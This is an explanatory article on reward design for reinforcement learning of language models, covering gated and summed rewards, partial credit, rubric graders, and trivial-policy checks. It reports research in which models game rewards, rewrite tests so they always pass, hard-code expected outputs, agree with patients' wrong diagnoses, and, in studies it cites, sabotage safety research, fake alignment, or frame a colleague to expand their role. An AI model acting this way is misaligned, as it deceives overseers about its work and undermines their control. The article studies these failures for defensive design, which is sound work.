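Suppose a model has to solve a math problem and put its final answer in a box. The scorer gives 0.2 for the box and 0.8 for a correct answer. A boxed guess that is never right earns 0.2. If a serious attempt always ends with a box, it earns an average of 0.2 plus 0.8 times its chance of being correct, so trying earns more than guessing whenever that chance is above zero.

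That changes if trying puts the box at risk. Long solutions can run out of tokens before the model writes its final answer. Say that 70% of serious attempts reach the box and 5% are correct. They earn 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 on average, which is less than the guess earns. In general, if a serious attempt keeps the format with probability *f* and is correct with probability *p*, it is worth making when

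*p* > (format weight ÷ answer weight) × (1 − *f*)

In this example the threshold is 7.5%. With equal weights it would be 30%.

A gate makes one part of the reward conditional on another, and its direction matters:

| Answer | Plain sum | Format counts only if the answer is correct | Answer counts only if the format is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, not boxed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
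| Wrong, boxed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, not boxed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If format counts only when the answer is correct, the guess earns nothing and the serious attempt earns 0.05 (assuming the correct solutions all reach the box), so trying is again the better choice. If instead the answer counts only when the format is correct, guessing remains better, because the guess still earns 0.20 and the attempt 0.18. A scorer that looks for the answer only inside the box applies this second rule automatically.

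The gate is useful, but it gives 0 for everything to a model that never solves the problem, so under GRPO the model doesn't learn the format either. Credit for format alone can help at that stage, as it seems to have done for the search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained.

### Short answers instead of correct ones

Li and colleagues, whose model answered "1" to a remainder problem to earn a brevity reward, also worked out when adding rewards together leads to this behavior. They compare two strategies. The first aims for the easy reward, always gets it, and is also correct with probability η. The second aims for a correct answer. It earns both rewards with probability η; otherwise, it misses the easy reward and is correct with probability ρ.

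If the total reward is the average of the two, the easy strategy leads by

½(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy earns more reward than the other (0.55 versus 0.505), even though it is correct 10% of the time and the other is correct 91% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, with sampling noise averaged out, converges to the easy strategy from any starting point whenever η and ρ are both below 1. The proof covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives some credit for earning just one.

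Giving correctness more weight helps in expectation. The strategy that aims at correctness then earns more whenever ρ exceeds the easy reward's weight divided by the weight for correctness, which is 0.25 for weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But on a hard problem, a group of rollouts may contain no correct answer. Only the easy reward then differs between rollouts, and its weight has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

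They tested this on math problems with two easy rewards. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The other rewarded any negative final answer, a deliberate flaw, since only about 5% of the problems have one. These are the shares of problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Reward | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative, 1.7 billion | Negative, 4 billion |
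|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 easy reward | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| 1 only if both are earned | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, answers shrank to nine tokens, only enough for a guess. Lowering the easy reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, which left 0.9 for the other reward, worked for the larger model with the negative-answer reward but failed in the other three cases. On the smaller model, the change delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

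The gate gives 1 for an answer that earns both rewards, 0.5 for one that is only correct, and 0 for everything else. It lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points in the brevity runs, but solutions became 33% and 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

Requiring both rewards also gives nothing for a short wrong answer, yet it failed in the brevity runs, probably because it gives nothing for a long correct solution either. Almost none of the untrained models' answers were both short and correct, so an occasional lucky guess was the easiest source of reward. A gate has to reward the harder requirement, in this case correctness, even when the easier one isn't met.

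A designer also has to decide which reward should be the gate. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each reward separately for 300 steps and chose the reward that changed the model least, on the theory that shortcuts look unlike anything the original model writes. They ended up with correctness every time. But this method takes an extra training run for each reward, and most designers already know which reward matters most.

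### Easy parts that lead to the hard one

Sums work better when the easy parts are steps towards the hard one. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A response earned credit for correct format, for a query that ran, and for returning the right result. A trivial query could earn the first two. But a query has to run to return the right result, so a model can pursue the hard part without giving up the easy credit. In Li and colleagues' terms, η is close to 1 and the easy strategy has almost no lead.

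With a plain sum, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 53.9% to 65.4%. But a sum gives the same total to a well-formatted query that fails to run and a badly formatted one that runs but returns the wrong result. Standardising each reward separately within the group before adding them distinguishes these cases, and raised accuracy to 67.3%. Zhai and colleagues reached 68.6% by also applying each reward mainly to the tokens that affected it, so that a wrong column name receives most of the penalty for a wrong result.

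Standardising each reward separately does not resolve the conflict between them. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, it left the two models at 0.151 and 0.217, about as bad as the plain sum.

### WebShop: a higher score but no more successful purchases

An early text environment shows a milder version of the problem. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. An agent reads a request, searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size or color, and buys something. Its reward is

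type match × (matching attributes + matching options + price) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

where price counts as 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise. The type match works as a soft gate. It lowers the whole reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat.

One request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. These requirements are two attributes, one option (the color) and a price, so an agent that finds the right shoe but never selects the color earns 3/4. A program that searched for the text of the request and bought the first result, without selecting any options, scored 45.6 out of 100 on average but fully satisfied only 9.6% of requests.

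Yao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human shoppers, then continued with reinforcement learning. They also tried both agents on 100 requests at Amazon and eBay:

| Store | Average score, before and after | Full success, before and after | Option score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 59.9 → 62.4 | 29.1% → 28.7% | 45.2 → 38.9 |
| Amazon | 61.5 → 65.9 | 27% → 25% | 53.7 → 47.0 |
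| eBay | 58.2 → 62.3 | 21% → 21% | 52.3 → 39.5 |

Reinforcement learning therefore raised the average score without raising the success rate. The changes in success are too small to count as a decline, but the option score fell in all three stores. The agent also visited about half as many pages per purchase. It got better at finding roughly the right product but worse at selecting the options a buyer needs, such as a particular shoe size.

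The same searches could have produced better results. A program that could check the hidden reward used the request text as its only search, tried every result and every combination of options, and fully satisfied 85.4% of requests. Yao and colleagues attribute the agent's lower option score to too little exploration. The reward probably contributed, since it gives most of the credit before the agent selects anything.

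They later planned a second version of WebShop, with attribute and option scores closer to human judgement. Papers still used the original formula in 2025, including *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) counts a purchase as a success only if it earns the full reward.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

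The obvious way to give partial credit on a programming task is to reward the share of tests that a program passes. Agentica and Together AI instead trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with a reward of 1 if a program passed every selected test and 0 otherwise. They argued that partial credit invites reward hacking, because a model could print the known answers to public tests or pass only the easy cases. DeepCoder reached 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, about eight points more than the model it started from. This result shows that all-or-nothing credit can work, but it doesn't show that partial credit would have done worse.

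Li and colleagues' runs on problems from DeepCoder's training data support the first point with smaller models. With a reward for passing all tests, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 0.176 to 0.325 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.459 to 0.593 for a 4-billion-parameter model. When they added an equal reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, the models learned to write programs that exit immediately, and the shares fell to 0.000 and 0.108. With the gate, the shares were 0.335 and 0.585.

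Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, argue for partial credit. They first tested three existing models on competition problems. The best passed all tests on 14.3% of problems and the worst on 1.3%, so an all-or-nothing reward would seldom be anything but zero. About a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because the program computed a value but had no print statement. Sijwali and Saha therefore score programs in stages:

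| Stage reached | Score |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × *k*/*T* |

The total reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from a program that looks for risky code.

The stages reward progress, but they also give 0.6 to a one-line program that prints 0 for every problem. Sijwali and Saha report that about 60% of failed programs printed the wrong output, 25% printed nothing, and 15% crashed, ran too long or ran out of memory. If the last group earns 0.2, the average failure earns 0.49. If we ignore syntax errors and partly passed tests, a serious attempt then scores higher on average than printing 0 only if it succeeds more than 22% of the time, and none of the three models succeeded that often. Lower scores for the early stages would reduce this threshold.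 If printing something earned 0.1, for example, almost any chance of success would make a serious attempt worthwhile.

Sijwali and Saha do not report that their model learned this trick, but their evidence is thin. They tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 problems. After supervised training, nine of its 20 programs were valid Python and none passed a test. After the longest reinforcement-learning run, 12 were valid and one passed at least one test. Two other reinforcement-learning runs produced only three and five valid programs. They did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

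The published average rewards also don't match the formula. Every program got full marks for security, even those that didn't parse, so with 12 of the 20 programs valid, the average reward should be at least 0.47. The paper reports 0.41, which suggests that the evaluation left out the partial credit.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. DeepCoder started from a model that already solved about half of its test problems, so it could often earn an all-or-nothing reward, whereas Sijwali and Saha's model would almost never have earned one.

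### Graders that accept half-met criteria

A rubric reward is a weighted sum with many more parts. A language model grades each answer against criteria specific to the question, and the reward is the share of the criteria's total weight that it credits. This allows reinforcement learning on questions without a single right answer, but the result depends on both the grader and the criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The weak grader had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria,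 and the strong one on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. Larger models had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine with the weak grader and climbed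 by about 25 points.

The panel rejected 53,447 credited criteria in all, and a language model sorted these errors by cause. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for symptoms and treatment, and the answer gives only symptoms |
| The grader reads in something the answer does not state | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, and the answer only recommends seeing a doctor |
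| The grader accepts a related point or the general topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a maximum dose, and the answer discusses dosage in general |

The grading instructions required the model to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so better instructions alone may not prevent the first error. Splitting "symptoms and treatment" into two criteria would turn the error into ordinary partial credit. That would not help with the other two errors, which together make up almost two thirds of the cases.

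The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model was apparently producing more of what graders already tended to accept, rather than discovering new exploits.

On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, the strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. A rejection by all three panel members is therefore good evidence of an error, but not proof. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

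*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes an experiment in which models learned to exploit even the stronger judge meant to catch them. When the training judge reasoned before grading, the trained model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark by also fooling the evaluation judge. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a testbed for planting such biases and a system that checks the model's answers for signs of hacking.

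Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability should rise if training works. It tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it in every run, whereas the weak grader's reward gave no sign that training should stop.

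In the same check, the panel gave the untrained model's medical answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. This was about twice the highest score that reinforcement learning with the weak grader reached when the model could not see the rubric. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubric items required, so much of what it had to learn was which points a rubric was likely to contain.

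### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

The strong grader removed most of the false credit but did not make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers changed:

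| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this, because criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A list of things to include therefore encourages padding, as rewarding recall does. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those against errors or unwanted content, down from 51.6%. Disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4% of those the rubrics required. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

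Even a perfect grader would reward these additions, because the rubric asks for them. A weak grader makes the problem worse by also crediting points that the answer doesn't really contain. The overall rating of the medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

However, the comparison without a rubric would rate a longer answer lower than a shorter one with the same error rate. The judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and their scale for factual correctness used the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong. When the model satisfied more of the criteria that checked whether content was present, its answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims barely changed. The evidence that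 the answers became bloated is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model became less accurate.

On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench rubrics giving more weight to avoiding errors (22.5%), but that weighting cannot explain the smaller decline, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the judges gave these ratings without seeing any rubric. Answers to these questions also lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

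The natural remedy is to add criteria for errors, padding and irrelevant material, or to give them more weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Writing such criteria is harder than listing the facts an answer should contain, because an answer can go wrong in far more ways than a rubric can list.

### Repetition and stray text in stories

A rubric for fiction has the same weaknesses, and its criteria are vaguer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed 13-item rubric to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version, as scored by an outside judge, stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The stories' score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58. Some stories also contained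 stray non-English text, in one case in the middle of the opening sentence.

Despite these flaws, the judge preferred the stories to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons. Training with the fixed rubric improved the stories at first, but further training raised the reward without improving them.

Motwani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

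They therefore begin with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. The judge also compares the stories in a group two at a time instead of scoring each one, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This keeps the rewards from all rising towards the maximum. Stories from the resulting model won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and their repetition score fell to 7.52. Human annotators preferred them to the untrained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

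For stories, most of the improvement came from the comparisons. Using comparisons with all criteria present from the start gave a win rate of 69.6%, whereas adding criteria gradually without comparisons gave 55.7%. On health questions, adding criteria gradually mattered more than the comparisons. It raised the HealthBench score by 13.4% without comparisons and 14.6% with them, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to health criteria being easier to check, which lets a judge score an answer reliably without comparing it with another.

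*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler change to the target, leaving out random criteria during training. In Motwani and colleagues' story experiment, this raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%. But it failed when Li and colleagues tried it on a sum of rewards for correct, short and negative math answers. The model exploited the easy rewards for short and negative answers and lost much of its accuracy. The gate on correctness prevented this, but stories have no single criterion that could serve as such a gate.

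Comparing stories also takes far more computing time. A group of eight stories has 28 pairs, so a judge using all 13 criteria makes 364 comparisons per prompt.

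## Whether models that learn to game one score do so elsewhere

A model that pads its topic lists to raise an F1 reward may have learned only to assign extra topics to news articles. It may also have learned to list too much in other tasks, or to look for easy points wherever there is a score. The most worrying possibility is that it starts to deceive or harm people in situations that have nothing to do with scores. Researchers call this last kind of spread, from a narrow fault in training to bad behavior in general, emergent misalignment.

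Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks. The work closest to text metrics taught models to game by example, without any reward.

### Learning from harmless examples

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of short, harmless tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Each request includes the scoring method, and the sample answer exploits it. In an invented example, a user asks for a product description and will score it by how many of ten keywords it contains, and the answer is just the ten keywords.

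After supervised training on answers that gamed their tasks, the models also gamed tasks they had not seen before. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down, but the Qwen models showed little of this.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained another Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, on 605 of the gamed answers and as many ordinary ones. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how much the Qwen model gamed 150 new tasks of the same kinds. The score rose from 20.9 before training to 63.5 afterwards. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the gamed answers with good-faith answers to the same requests, the score fell by 21.0 points.

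Misalignment on unrelated questions rose only slightly. Epifano asked the model 56 open questions, 20 times each. About 9 to 16 of the 1,120 answers (0.8% to 1.4%) were misaligned, depending on the version of the training data, compared with five (0.45%) for the untrained model.

Even this small rise may not be caused by gaming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's answers more harmful, so it compares each suspect model with one trained on harmless data. Epifano's baseline of 0.45% comes from a model with no extra training. On the other hand, mixing in ordinary examples can hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the training data. Epifano mentions this risk but did not test for it.

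### Cheating on program tests

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. Apart from a small format reward, it earns credit whenever the test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any solution passes.

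Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of these solutions (1.2%) involved cheating, but that was enough for several models to learn it. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 85% to 96% of its attempts, depending on the sampling temperature, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

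The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and measured the share of passing solutions that cheated. It rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in code. The models used a different method here, writing the expected outputs into their programs, so they had learned more than one way to cheat. But these figures probably overstate the increase in cheating. If training made the models worse at honest programming, fewer honest solutions would pass the visible tests, and the cheating share would rise even with no extra cheating.

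Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that, after training to game coding tasks, their model gave in more often in conversation to users who disagreed with a correct answer (58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%), even though it was never rewarded for giving in. But this training also rewarded the model for escaping a detector, which may have taught it a more general kind of evasion than an ordinary reward would.

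*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest effects. Researchers at Anthropic told models about possible hacks, in the prompt or through specially written training documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from the company's production training. Models that learned to hack the tests also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their developers' aims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that hacking on real coding problems led to deceptive behavior.

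Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result with open models have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found that most of its models learned to hack, but that misalignment varied widely between models and tests. One of the most misaligned models, with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a colleague. The model did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved in an average of 2.4% of cases on the other five tests. A comparison model, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became slightly more misaligned.

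Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In five training runs, they found that misalignment rose along with hacking. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. When the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had not learned to hack.

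Two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, learned to hack a varied set of coding tasks and then hacked some new ones. However, they did not become more misaligned on tests like Anthropic's. Nobody had told these models about the hacks beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a progression from local shortcuts to a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards, and in some cases to strategic deception. Results from open models suggest that a model can stop partway through this progression. Cheating on one program test often leads to cheating on others, but the evidence that it leads to wider misconduct is much less consistent.

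None of these programming studies used an overlap score such as F1. Their rewards depended mainly on whether a program passed its tests, and a model could earn full credit by cheating, without doing any real work. Under F1, an extra topic label usually raises the average only a little, and a model still has to do most of the task to score well.

### Differences between models

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning produced very little hacking in the first place. The research group created about 750 coding problems, each with a scorer that had one of 26 kinds of flaw. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly or not at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the flawed scorer's reward and a secure scorer's reward. In the published run, this gap grew about five times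 more slowly than the reward itself, and much of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. These are approximate rates for two of the models:

| Model | Exploits when asked to | Exploits when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 35% | 25% |

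Both models were about equally good at finding new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them unprompted. Telling the models to cheat would therefore not reveal this difference.

GPT-OSS models are not always more prone to hacking. When Golechha and colleagues described the hacks only in training documents, both of their Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on data that included a few cheating examples, and its cheating rate later peaked at more than 80% of attempts. A model's training before reinforcement learning may affect hacking as much as its model family does.

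### Hacking learned from correct answers

A model can hack more after training even if every answer in its training data is honest. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini was given coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The prompt told it to pass all the tests, even if it had to add a special case for the incorrect one, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those solutions and trained the model only on honest ones, with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model then hacked more often than before training. When the researchers left the original prompt in place during training, the model hacked less often than before.

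The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers, which taught the model to think about the tests as well as to write correct programs. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have checked this explanation. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, did so less after training on the same data.

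Similarly, an exact-match reward gives lucky answers the same score as reasoned ones. If a model answers *earn* because most business stories are about company earnings, and happens to be right, training reinforces that reasoning too. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where a special prompt had made the model reason extensively about passing tests.

### What might happen with F1 and Jaccard

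No study appears to have directly tested whether over-long lists or a drift to common labels, learned from an ordinary F1 or Jaccard reward, spread to other tasks. A few results hint that over-listing might. The emotion model that Lian and colleagues trained kept naming fine shades of emotion on sentiment tests where one simple label would have been enough. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics also wrote longer answers on HealthBench, a separate test. Both new tasks were close to the training tasks.

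A habit of wording can spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs as training data, which probably strengthened the habit. The habit of adding "one more label just in case" could spread in the same way, since many tasks call for a list.

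Always giving the most common label is harder to transfer to a different task. A model that learns to answer *earn*, the most common label in one task, can't use that answer to assign medical codes, so it could transfer only the more general habit of answering without reading closely.

There is less reason to expect a model trained on F1 to start gaming other kinds of scores. The requests in *School of Reward Hacks* mention the scoring method, so a model can learn to look for the method and exploit it. A news-labeling prompt usually doesn't mention F1, so a model can learn to write longer lists without representing them as a way to raise a score. That could change if the model reasons before it answers. If it writes that adding a doubtful topic is worthwhile because the topic might match, training can reinforce this argument, which applies to many other tasks.

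Broad misalignment seems least likely. Jose and Stastny attribute it to models already associating reward hacking with bad behavior, which would explain why calling the hacks acceptable prevented the spread. Rewriting a test so that it always passes is plainly cheating, but adding the label *corn* to an article that might be about corn is at worst careless, and is often the best answer for a model that is unsure.

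A direct test could train two copies of a model on the same articles, one with F1 as the reward and one with a reward that gives no advantage for extra labels, and then compare them on other tasks. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a suitable question, in which a student wants advice on a research paper and will judge it by the number of relevant references. Of the four answers, the misaligned one is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not. *Alignment Forecasting* counts a fault as having spread only if it becomes significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would cause. In a test of over-listing, the second copy would serve as the harmlessly fine-tuned model.

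## How designers test and guard an environment

Designers can find some of a reward's faults before training by scoring a policy that does no real work. Other checks need samples from the untrained model, logs from the training run, or a second model used to look for hacking.

### Scoring policies that skip the task

The designer writes a few trivial policies, scores their answers and compares their scores with those of an honest but weak model. If a trivial policy scores higher, training may push the model towards it.

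Suppose there are ten articles and three possible topics:

| Article | True topics | Topic names in the text | Weak model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *grain* | *grain*, *trade* | *grain* |
| 2 | *grain* | none | *grain* |
| 3 | *grain* | *wheat* | *wheat* |
| 4 | *grain* | *trade* | *trade* |
| 5 | *grain*, *wheat* | *grain*, *wheat* | *grain*, *wheat* |
| 6 | *grain*, *wheat* | *grain*, *wheat* | *wheat* |
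| 7 | *grain*, *wheat* | *wheat* | *trade* |
| 8 | *trade* | *trade* | *trade* |
| 9 | *trade* | *trade* | *trade* |
| 10 | none | *trade* | *grain* |

The third column matters if the scorer searches the whole response for topic names. A model could then paste in the article, and every topic name in it would count as an answer. These are the average scores, with full marks for a blank answer to article 10:

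| Policy | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *grain* | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| All three topics | 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Blank answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Copy of the article | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Weak model | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Always answering *grain* scores higher than the weak model under F1 and the same under Jaccard. The weak model scores higher only under exact match. Ten articles are too few to be conclusive, but the same script can score the whole training set in seconds. Three topics allow only eight constant answers, so a designer can try them all, but with a hundred topics, a designer can reasonably start with the most common label sets.

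Balancing the classes or raising the Tversky weight *b* for missed labels would help here. The constant answer gets partial credit on three articles where it omits *wheat*, while the weak model gets partial credit on only one, so the weak model scores higher when *b* exceeds 1. At *b* = 2, it scores 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the constant answer.

A variation on this check measures how much of a score comes from reading the article. The designer scores each answer against the true topics of a randomly chosen article instead of the article it was written for. The constant policy still gets an F1 of 0.60, while the weak model drops from 0.57 to 0.36 on average. The test also works on a model partway through training.

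A model that copies its input will agree with any opinion the input contains. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat environment in which patients suggest their own diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. A response earns 1 if it matches a physician's answer, 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always agrees could earn 1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of about 0.75. A model that ignores the suggestions would have to be right about three quarters of the time to match that, and the average success rate on the training questions was about 25% at the start. Wong and colleagues call agreement a suboptimal strategy, which is true for a model that knows the answers. A weak model earns more on average by agreeing,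 and their model did learn to agree.

For agents, the trivial policies are scripts that repeat one successful action until they run out of turns. Such a script would have exposed the flaw in the slide agent's review bonus, which broke the rule for safe shaping.

### Sums and gates in OpenEnv

These checks are easier if the reward consists of separate parts. OpenEnv, a library for building training environments, calls each part a rubric, which here means any piece of code that returns a score and not only a list of criteria. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the documentation for this feature, describes three ways to combine them:

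- `WeightedSum` adds the scores with weights that must total 1.
- `Gate` returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the score on unchanged.
- `Sequential` runs the parts in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does, without running the rest.

One example in the documentation gives a program no reward unless it compiles and passes at least half of the tests. The reward is then 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. With full marks for style, a program that hard-codes the answers to exactly half of the tests would therefore earn 0.65, while one that passes slightly fewer would earn nothing. The documentation's complete sample environment leaves out the requirement to pass half of the tests, so a tidy program that compiles but passes none earns 0.3. Running a trivial policy in each environment would reveal these weaknesses.

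To block all other credit, a gate has to come before the weighted sum. Another example puts the compilation gate inside the sum, where it controls only its own 0.2 of the reward. Code that doesn't compile loses that 0.2 and fails its tests, but can still get 0.3 for style.

`named_rubrics()` lists every part with its latest score. Hugging Face recommends logging these scores during training, and logging them does not change the reward. An environment can also run a rubric and leave its score out of the reward, so a designer can record exact match while training on F1. Since each part stores only its latest score, averaging scores over a batch requires a hook, a small function that runs each time the part returns a score. Parts after a failed gate don't run, so the designer needs to distinguish missing scores from zeros in the log.

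### How often the shortcut appears before training

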